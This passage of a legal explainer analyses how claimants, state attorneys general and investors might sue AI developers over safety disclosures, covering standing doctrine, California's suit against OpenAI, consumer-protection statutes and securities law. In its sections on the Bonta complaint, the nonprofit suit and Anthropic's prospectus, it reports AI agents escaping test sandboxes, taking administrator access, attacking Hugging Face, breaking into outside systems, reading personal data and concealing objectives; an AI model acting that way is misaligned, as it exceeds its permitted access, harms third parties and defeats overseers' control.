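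All 8,185 class members also complained about missing information, because TransUnion had sent them copies of their files without the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned it but left out a required summary of their rights. Kavanaugh allowed only Ramirez to sue over this, since nothing showed that anyone else had opened the letters. The US government, which supported neither side, argued that the missing information was an injury in itself, as in *Akins*. Kavanaugh replied that the class members had received the information in the wrong format, and that *Akins* involved a law entitling the whole public to information. He added that they had identified no "downstream consequences", such as losing the chance to correct an error before a lender saw it.

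SB 53 entitles the whole public to a report, so a claimant could argue that *Akins* still governs. *TransUnion* compared a false credit file that is never sent out to a letter left in a drawer, which harms no one, but a claimant under SB 53 would be complaining precisely that the safety report was kept from the public. Other parts of the *TransUnion* opinion favour developers. Kavanaugh wrote that private claimants are not accountable to the public, and that it is for the executive branch to decide which breaches to pursue.

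### What appeals courts have done since

Federal judges disagree about whether Kavanaugh's remark on downstream consequences applies to laws that require public disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) reported "substantial confusion" and noted that the Supreme Court had passed up a chance to resolve it in March 2026.

Much of the recent law comes from suits by the Public Interest Legal Foundation, which asks states for their voter rolls under a federal law that opens such records to public inspection. In 2025 the Third and Sixth Circuits held that the foundation lacked standing because it had not shown that being refused the records had adequate consequences. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the foundation in 2026, reasoning that *TransUnion* had not changed *Akins*.

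The Seventh Circuit avoided the question on 19 August 2026 in *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Meagan Wolfe* (Sykes, 2026). It found standing because Wisconsin charged $12,500 for a copy of its list, which is an ordinary financial injury. The foundation lost on other grounds. Chief Judge Brennan, concurring, described the split among the courts and asked the Supreme Court to resolve it.

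Nine days later the Eighth Circuit sided with the stricter courts. Loken (2026), in *Public Interest Legal Foundation, Inc. v. Steve Simon*, rejected all four harms that the foundation attributed to Minnesota's refusal. Loken found that the foundation's claim that it could not scrutinise the state's records merely restated the lack of information. Its claims that its educational work and publications suffered and that its own knowledge went out of date were unrelated to the interests that Congress wanted to protect. Its claim that it had to move staff from other projects failed under the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on groups that spend money to oppose a policy. In June, Utah (2026) argued for a similar rule in another appeal.

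Claimants have done better when an official source has disappeared. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found that watchdog groups had standing after the government took down a legally required database of its spending decisions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management*. The court was deciding whether the database should return during the appeal. The parties were still disputing standing in May 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Amicus Brief in CREW v. OMB* (2026).

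Suing over an incomplete report is harder than suing over a missing one. The Fourth Circuit (2025) turned away animal-welfare groups who complained that the government's published inspection reports on animal research left out some violations. A user who sued over a vague transparency report would probably be turned away too.

The three states with AI disclosure laws fall under three different federal appeals courts, and the answer differs in each.

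| State | Federal appeals court | Is being denied the information enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Ninth Circuit | Yes, under the 2026 voter-roll ruling |
| New York | Second Circuit | No, a 2022 ruling requires downstream consequences |
| Illinois | Seventh Circuit | Not decided since *TransUnion* |

California's position matters most, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. But the Ninth Circuit ruling concerned records a state held under federal law, so a developer would argue that it should not extend to a private company's duty under state law.

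### A researcher, a journalist and a customer

Suppose a state lets "any person" sue over a missing transparency report, and Developer A has not published one. A university researcher wants A's pathogen results for a study, a journalist wants them for an article, and the small company that paid A $240 wants to know what it bought.

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, all three could probably sue in federal court, since the law entitles them to the report and A has withheld it. Elsewhere the researcher would struggle, because Loken held that studying and evaluating records is not enough. Her best argument would be based on the purpose of the law. In a 2026 decision the Third Circuit required adverse consequences as well as a denial of information, and courts using such tests generally ask whether the claimant suffered the kind of harm that legislators meant to prevent. If the statute declared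 that outside experts should be able to check developers' safety claims, her blocked study would fit that purpose much better than the foundation's newsletters fitted the purpose of the voting law. She could also point out that she has no other source, whereas the foundation could have obtained Minnesota's list by recruiting one registered voter.

The journalist has the same difficulty, because Loken's rejected list included articles and blog posts. A financial loss would give her a stronger claim. If a magazine cancelled her $600 commission because A's results were unavailable, she has lost money, though A would argue that the magazine's decision caused the loss. Paying an expert to test A's model would probably not help, because she would have chosen to spend that money, whereas Wisconsin demanded its fee from the foundation.

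The customer has the strongest claim if the missing report affected a decision. For example, a hospital might have a rule against renewing AI contracts until it has reviewed the developer's risk results. If the missing report forced it to buy a more expensive product, the extra expense would clearly be a downstream consequence. A customer who never noticed that the report was missing is more like the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, many of whom, Kavanaugh wrote, would have learned of their injury only when a cheque arrived.

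Each claimant also needs standing for each remedy. A customer that has cancelled its subscription might sue for money but struggle to get a court order requiring future reports.

### Going to state court, and being moved out of it

Article III binds only federal courts, so a state can let people who have not been injured sue in its own courts. California did this with Proposition 65, and the Illinois Supreme Court read that state's biometric privacy law the same way. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, warned that the ruling might leave state courts as the only place to bring such claims. The researcher and the journalist could sue in state court if the state's law allowed it. *Steel Co.* would not stop a state judge from imposing a penalty after A had posted its report late.

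State courts have their own standing rules, and some resemble the federal ones. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeal court held that a job applicant who had suffered no harm could not sue in state court over a defective notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. People who have not been harmed need a statute that clearly allows them to sue, as Proposition 65 does.

A defendant can move a case to federal court if the claimant could have filed it there. For claims under state law, the sum at stake must usually exceed the same thresholds as in the biometric suits, and in an individual suit the parties must be from different states. A company generally cannot move an individual suit out of its home state's courts, so one filed in California against a San Francisco developer would generally stay in state court. The developer could try to move a larger case out of New York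 or Illinois courts.

A developer that moves the case to federal court must show that the claimant has standing. It would therefore have to argue that the missing report injured the claimant, while preparing to deny this at trial. If the judge finds no standing at any point before final judgment, the case returns to state court, so the developer delays the case without getting it dismissed. The developer may even have to defend two cases, because a federal judge can keep the claims of people who lost money and return the rest, much as the Seventh Circuit divided the claims over the fingerprint-reading vending machines.

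Some claimants try to avoid a move to federal court by stating in their complaint that they have suffered no loss. That works only under a law that does not require a loss. A customer suing under California's Unfair Competition Law has to allege lost money, and the developer can point to that allegation to show a federal judge the required injury.

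## Deception suits against OpenAI: what a state must prove and what a user must prove

A customer who sues under California's Unfair Competition Law has to allege lost money, but the state does not. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta used that law to accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. He can win without proving that anyone believed the company. A subscriber who made the same accusation would have to prove much of what he can leave out, though how much depends on where she sues. New York and the District of Columbia require less than California in some respects.

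### The assurances and the evidence against them

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. He alleges that the company promised robust monitoring, described its experimental testing as strictly controlled and constantly overseen, and said that it tested models in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.

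Bonta's main evidence against these assurances is the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately experiments without protections that it builds into its released models, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

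OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. This gap is harder to use in court than the one between Developer B's published pathogen result and its true one, because B's figure was false, while a list of 27 real incidents misleads only if OpenAI presented it as complete or readers would naturally take it that way. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as losing control. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are self-reported and are not confirmed cyberattacks.

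California Attorney General Bonta could demand information from OpenAI before he sued. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, he had a figure of more than 80 incidents before he filed. A private claimant can't compel a company to hand over documents until she has sued, and she may first have to defeat a motion to dismiss.

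### Why the state needs no victim

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. Proposition 64 requires only private plaintiffs to show that they lost money, and a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. The state therefore has to prove what OpenAI told people, how a reasonable person would understand it, and that this understanding was wrong.

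OpenAI can still argue that some of its assurances were puffery, meaning boasts too vague to prove false. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeal court held that a satellite TV company's promise of "crystal clear" video was puffery, but its promise of 50 channels was a factual claim that customers could test. Under that distinction, a promise of "robust" monitoring is closer to puffery, while a statement that a test environment is sealed off from the internet is closer to a factual claim.

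The company might also argue that its statements about research were contributions to a public debate, not sales talk. Nike made that argument after a Californian, Marc Kasky, sued it over its public defence of working conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike, four to three. It reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers, so its statements received only the limited constitutional protection given to commercial speech. The reasoning still helps Bonta, but a private claimant could no longer bring the case as Kasky did, without claiming any loss of his own.

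The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. Bonta doesn't have to prove that OpenAI made a false statement. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in a special way. Hugging Face could probably meet that test, but an ordinary ChatGPT user who faces the same risk as everyone else could not.

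California wants the judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained unlawfully and give up profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

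That sum is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million maximum, but a deceptive message sent to many people can count as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading messages about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had sent 100,000 misleading messages to Californians, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

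OpenAI has so far responded in public rather than in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press, he also cited the technical and independent reports the company has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. The industry comparison might help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unreasonable, which matters for the nuisance claim. Neither that comparison nor improvements made after the attack show whether the earlier assurances were true. No judge had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

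### Why Bonta did not sue for the SB 53 penalty

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, and Bonta requests penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. He invokes SB 53 in neither place, so he has brought no direct claim under that disclosure statute, which only he can enforce. He could still rely on a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice in his Unfair Competition Law claim, as private claimants might.

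His allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would suit that approach. If those policies are part of the published frontier AI framework, the alleged failure would breach SB 53's duty to follow the framework, and good faith would be no defence. If they are ordinary internal rules, SB 53 doesn't require the company to follow them.

SB 53 fits the rest of the case poorly. The attack didn't meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, and its ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework. A promise that a sandbox works may or may not concern a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, while the Unfair Competition Law does not. Finally, SB 53's penalty section provides only for penalties, but Bonta wants a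 judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

Bonta's choice suggests that a general law against deception is currently more useful against a developer than SB 53, which was written for developers, at least when a test goes wrong without causing a disaster. It doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, because Bonta can investigate further and add claims. It also doesn't show how the act would work against a developer that published nothing, which is the easiest breach to prove under SB 53.

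### Florida and the other states

Florida had already sued OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, over statements much closer to what ordinary customers see. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and describes advertisements that present ChatGPT as useful for healthcare, car repairs and running a 2,000-acre farm. Florida alleges that these advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, and cites a study by broadcasters in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. It also objects to OpenAI's assurances to parents that the product is safe for teenagers.

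Some of these statements are easier to challenge than others. Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like puffery, though Florida can argue that it and the rest of the campaign together gave a false impression. An assurance that a specific parental control works is a factual claim that an expert could test.

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida also sued Altman personally, alleging that he directed the company's safety policies and chose which features to release. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. According to EPIC, the state also wants an order barring OpenAI from collecting children's data without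 notice. Florida disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. In a separate letter from the Iowa Attorney General, fifteen attorneys general warned that the Hugging Face attack might have violated consumer-protection laws. They told OpenAI to preserve its records on the attack, earlier break-ins by its models, and staff concerns about test safeguards.

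### The same facts in a Californian subscriber's hands

Suppose a Californian pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and learns in July that OpenAI's sandbox failed. Her $20 is enough of a loss, but to claim deception she must also prove that she relied on the company's assurances. In *Tobacco II* the California Supreme Court made reliance somewhat easier to prove. If a statement is material, a judge can infer that the claimant relied on it, and someone exposed to a long advertising campaign doesn't have to identify which advertisements persuaded her.

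These rules help cases like Florida's more than cases like California's. A parent who subscribed after seeing repeated claims that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers has a plausible claim. But few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker isolates experimental models, and OpenAI would argue that the failure harmed Hugging Face, not its own subscribers. A hospital or bank that asked about testing before signing a contract could answer that argument, but a household probably couldn't.

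The subscriber could recover at most what she had paid if she won under the Unfair Competition Law. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages and lawyers' fees to people who buy for personal or household use, but a misrepresentation claim under that act requires reliance too.

Four nonprofit groups have sued without relying on a subscriber. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that AI agents have tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

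The private plaintiffs want only an injunction, but they must still show a loss of their own. For campaign groups, that will probably have to be diverted staff time, under the *Aetna* ruling. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued in the same San Francisco court, does not have to show a loss.

### New York: no reliance, but a stricter idea of loss

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law bans deceptive business practices, and section 350 bans false advertising. New York's highest court set out the test under section 349 in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995). The claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was directed at consumers, was misleading in a material way, and injured the claimant. Conduct is misleading if it would mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably, so the claimant doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

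In *Stutman v. Chemical Bank* (2000), the same court confirmed that reliance is not part of the test, so a subscriber doesn't have to prove that she would not have bought had she known the truth. Judges still generally expect her to have seen the misleading statement before she paid, because otherwise it is hard to show that the statement caused her loss. A New Yorker who never read anything about OpenAI's testing would therefore struggle almost as much as a Californian in the same position.

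New York is stricter than California about what counts as a loss. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers sought refunds, saying they would not have bought cigarettes if tobacco companies had not hidden how addictive they were. The court refused because being deceived into a purchase is not in itself an injury under section 349. California's lock buyers in *Kwikset* succeeded with much the same argument. A New York buyer must show something more, usually that the deception raised the price.

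For example, if a subscriber paid $240 for a year and an economist showed that the price would have been $216 without the false safety claims, she would have lost $24. Section 349 would give her $50, because it awards the greater of actual damages and $50. The judge can award up to three times her damages, capped at $1,000, if the violation was wilful or knowing, and can also add lawyers' fees. If the safety claim appeared in an advertisement, the false-advertising provision would give her at least $500.

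A lawyer would want to bring such claims as a class action. New York's procedural rules bar class actions for statutory minimum awards in state court, so a million subscribers with the same loss could seek only their actual damages of $24 million. In federal court they could seek the statutory minimum, $50 million in total, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010) that New York's restriction doesn't apply there. The overpayment should also satisfy the federal requirement of a concrete injury.

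*Oswego* also somewhat helps customers of Developer A, which published no transparency report. The court wrote that a business doesn't have to give each customer every fact relevant to them, but that the situation is different when the business alone has material information and fails to provide it. Developer A fits that description because only it knows what its tests found. The customer would still have to show what was missing, why it mattered to consumers and how it affected the price.

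### The District of Columbia: a group can sue for the public

The District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act removes most of these obstacles. A trade practice can violate the Act even if it has not misled, deceived or damaged any consumer. The Act bans misrepresenting a material fact, omitting one, or using "innuendo or ambiguity" about one, if doing so tends to mislead.

In the District of Columbia, a public-interest organisation can sue on behalf of consumers who could have brought the suit themselves, if it has enough connection to their interests to represent them properly. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), an animal-welfare group challenged advertisements for a meat range called "Natural Choice". The District's highest court held that the group didn't need an injury of its own, because the legislature had intended to let such groups sue even where they would lack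 standing in federal court.

An AI safety group could therefore use the facts alleged in California to argue in the District of Columbia that OpenAI's assurances tended to mislead ChatGPT users there. The group would have to prove that the assurances were misleading and concerned a material fact. It wouldn't need to buy a subscription, record its staff hours or find a user who had read the assurances. If OpenAI moved the case to federal court, that court would normally send it back because the group had not been injured.

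| Who sues over the same assurances | Must show a loss | Must show reliance | Can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | No | No | Injunction, $2,500 per violation, refunds and profits |
| Californian subscriber, Unfair Competition Law | Yes, and the price paid is enough | Yes | Refund and injunction |
| New York subscriber, section 349 | Yes, usually an inflated price | No | Injunction, and $50 or actual damages if greater |
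| Public-interest group in the District of Columbia | No | No | Injunction, and $1,500 per violation or triple damages if greater, payable to consumers |

The District's law is also limited to goods and services for personal, household or family use, so a model sold only to businesses may fall outside it. The statement must reach consumers in the District in connection with a product they could obtain. OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT probably meet that test, but a smaller developer's technical report on a model for laboratories might not.

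### What private claimants have pleaded so far

Private suits that cite an AI company's safety promises usually rest on physical or psychological harm. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user whose mental health collapsed sues under the Unfair Competition Law as well as for product liability and failure to warn. He alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. His lawyers quote Altman's answer to researchers who said safety had lost out to new products: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it."

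That sentence weakly supports a deception claim, because in it OpenAI admits a shortfall and promises only effort. The one-week test is much stronger evidence, but it more directly supports a claim that the product was unsafe than a claim that he bought it because of a false statement.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI over its retreat from its safety commitments before the Hugging Face attack. According to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, his main claims were product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, not deception. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, raising a constitutional defence, and MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025) reports that Hunt answered that Congress had left states free to regulate AI.

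A privacy promise supports a user's deception claim better than a promise to keep an experimental model in a sandbox, because it directly concerns her own conversations. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. They say people at outside companies review millions of them. It is easy to believe that a user would have typed less, or paid less, had she known this.

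The early rulings on AI products also concern what chatbots told people, not what developers published about safety. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with claims against the maker of Character.AI under the state's deceptive practices act and for negligence and product liability. Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and she alleged that the company's bots passed themselves off as real people and as therapists. The parties later settled, so the ruling shows only that the deception claim could proceed.

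The same month, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. She found that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Defamation has its own rules, but a judge in a consumer case similarly asks how a reasonable person would read a statement, so OpenAI can use the same warnings against Florida. Florida argues that the advertisements didn't carry those warnings.

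### How a required report helps, and how hedging defeats it

A transparency report must cover the developer's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, which a developer speaking voluntarily could leave out, and the developer must publish it by the day of release. The claimant therefore has a dated text that the company can't dismiss as an employee's careless remark. If the report gives a specific result, such as 2 dangerous answers out of 100, that figure is not puffery, and the claimant can compare it with the company's records once she obtains them.

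The legal requirement to disclose may also help a user show materiality, since legislators usually demand only information they think someone needs. A developer would answer that California's legislators wanted the information for officials and researchers, and that its importance to them doesn't prove it would matter to a subscriber.

Neither point helps much with reliance, so an SB 53 report is most useful to claimants who don't have to prove it. Developers publish these reports online, where people in the District can read them. If Developer B sold its model to consumers there, a public-interest group could sue over the false pathogen figure under the District's law, even though California gives the same group no right to enforce SB 53. Developer B would argue that a report required by a California statute isn't part of any sale in the District. That argument would be weaker if it linked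 to the report from the page where customers subscribe.

The wording of the report can by itself defeat a deception claim. A judge can check whether Developer C kept its firm promise of outside testing, but a promise of testing "where we consider it appropriate" is true whatever the developer does. Ambiguous wording is also a problem, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Attorney General could ask a judge to decide what the text required. A Californian suing for deception would also have to show that she had interpreted the framework as the critics did and had paid because of it.

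Warnings protect OpenAI less reliably than vague promises do. Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The company can argue that nobody who heard those warnings thought its models were harmless, but Bonta treats them as evidence that OpenAI knew the danger when it assured people that its test environment was secure. A general warning about AI doesn't correct that assurance, because it doesn't tell anyone that a particular safeguard has failed.

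Aspirational wording also failed to protect Coca-Cola in the District of Columbia, where the environmental group Earth Island Institute sued it for presenting itself as sustainable while producing huge quantities of plastic packaging. The trial judge dismissed the case because the company's statements were mostly about its goals. In August 2024 the District's highest court revived it, holding that statements of ambition can mislead if they suggest that a company is making serious efforts when it is not. On that reasoning, a developer that wrote "we aim to test every model before release" could not rely on the word "aim" if it had never hired anyone to do the testing.

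## Investors: one misstatement under two standards

People who buy an AI developer's shares can sue over false safety statements even if they have never used its products. US securities law gives them two main claims, and a single statement can give rise to both. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material error in its offering documents, even an honest one. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 covers almost anything a company tells the market, but investors must prove intent or recklessness.

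### Section 11: an honest mistake is no defence

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC. The main part is the prospectus, which tells buyers about the business and its risks. Under Section 11, a buyer can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact on the day it took effect. She can also sue if it left out a material fact that the SEC's rules required, or one whose absence made the rest misleading.

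The buyer doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. She has to prove that she relied on the misstatement only if she bought after the company had published an earnings statement covering at least a year after the registration took effect. The company can avoid liability by proving that she knew the truth when she bought, and can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

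Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a New York federal judge held the underwriters of a bowling-alley builder liable because their lawyers had accepted the company's answers without checking its records. On that reasoning, a bank selling an AI developer's shares should ask to see the outside evaluator's report on the latest model rather than accept the company's word that the model was tested. Unlike customer suits, Section 11 therefore gives underwriters a reason to check safety claims before the public relies on them.

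The main obstacle for a buyer is tracing her particular shares to the registered offering. When the messaging company Slack listed in 2019, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones went on sale together. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and couldn't tell which kind he had. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Section 11 covers only buyers of registered shares. Buyers must also sue within one year of when they should have discovered the error, and never more than three years after the offering.

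### Rule 10b-5: any statement, but a guilty mind

Rule 10b-5 applies to all buyers and sellers of a company's shares and to statements outside its formal filings, including blog posts, interviews and safety reports. Congress never expressly gave investors a right to sue under it, but federal courts have recognised an implied one since 1946.

An investor must prove scienter. Under a 1995 reform, her complaint must state facts that create a "strong inference" of it. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. She usually must meet this standard before she can demand the company's documents, which may contain the only proof that a test was skipped.

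She gets more help with proving reliance. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer that was in merger talks had publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement missed the higher price. The Supreme Court reasoned that in an efficient market the price reflects public information, including false information, so judges can presume that anyone who traded at that price relied on the false statement. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

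*Basic* also held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A small chance of an enormous disaster can therefore be material, which helps claimants whose complaints concern catastrophic risk.

Vague statements weaken the presumption of reliance. Goldman Sachs investors sued over assurances such as its claim to have "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges must consider how generic such statements are when deciding whether they affected the stock price, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the class action. A class action over an AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason.

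Finally, the investor must show that the falsehood caused her loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough, because she may have sold at an equally inflated price before the truth came out.

### The safety report that nobody published

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a threat to its business. One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the use of that fuel at sea. Macquarie did not discuss this in its filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the trend.

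The Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required disclosure. An investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor contrasted this with Section 11, which expressly covers the omission of required facts. She left open whether a pure omission could breach the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes.

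Developer A, which published no transparency report, is therefore safe from a Rule 10b-5(b) claim if it also told investors nothing about the subject. If it told them that it complied with all AI laws, that statement was false. If it announced that its model had passed an internal safety test but omitted that the model had failed three others, the announcement was a half-truth.

Section 11 is only slightly more useful against A. It covers facts that a company must put in its registration statement, whereas SB 53 requires a report on a website. However, SEC rules require companies to describe their material risks. Omitting a possible $1 million penalty would seldom be material for a company with revenue above $500 million, but omitting test results that might force it to withdraw its main product could be.

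### What Anthropic told its investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop large AI models, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Section 11 is most useful to people who bought in a recent offering, so the companies that listed long ago face mainly Rule 10b-5.

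Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), has an unusually long risk factors section. It fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models' goals match the company's "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

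Anthropic also disclosed specific incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes how four models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

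An earlier case against Alphabet shows why a company would disclose such events. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a shareholder suit proceed, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer that warned only that its models "could" escape a test would face the same argument if one already had.

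Much of Anthropic's other wording would be hard to prove false. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate. A claim about its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), would be more precise. The policy provides for risk reports and external reviews of them, but it changes and had reached version 3.4 by July. A claimant would have to compare the company's conduct with the version in force when the registration took effect.

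Critics think the company still understated the danger, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". A writer for The State of AI saw a legal risk if the filing is milder than a senior safety researcher's public statements, because he would then be on record contradicting it. But the likelihood of a catastrophe is a matter of opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company hides facts that undercut its basis. Public disagreement also helps the defence, since investors can hardly claim that the company hid a warning its own staff gave in public.

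Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety requires. He made the pledge outside the registration statement, so an investor who thought it false would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, with evidence that he did not mean it.

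### Investor suits over AI

The closest recent suit is a proposed class action that Denise Morand filed against Tesla and Elon Musk in federal court in Texas in August 2025. She alleged that they had overstated how well Tesla's self-driving technology worked and concealed a significant risk that its robotaxis would drive dangerously. Tesla's shares had fallen by about 6% over two days in June, after reports that the cars were speeding and entering the wrong lane during their first public test in Austin.

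In 2024, a San Francisco judge dismissed the complaint in an earlier shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because she considered some of the safety assurances puffery. Investors sued Apple in June 2025 over how soon new AI features would arrive, not whether they were safe.

### "We follow our published safety framework"

Suppose Developer C, which released a model without the outside test its framework promised, later sells 100 million shares to the public at $50 each. Its prospectus contains the sentence "we follow our published safety framework". Some months later, the shares are trading at $60 when a newspaper reveals that Developer C skipped the test. The price drops to $45 and stays there.

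The sentence was false. C would argue that it described a general policy, which no reasonable investor would read as a guarantee about each release. The fall in price is good evidence that investors cared.

The table shows the most that each investor could recover per share.

| Investor | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5, if executives knew | Rule 10b-5, if they made an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering at $50, still holds | $5 | $5, if she proves she relied on the sentence | Nothing |
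| Bought on the exchange at $60 before the news, still holds | $5, if he can trace his shares to the offering | $15 | Nothing |
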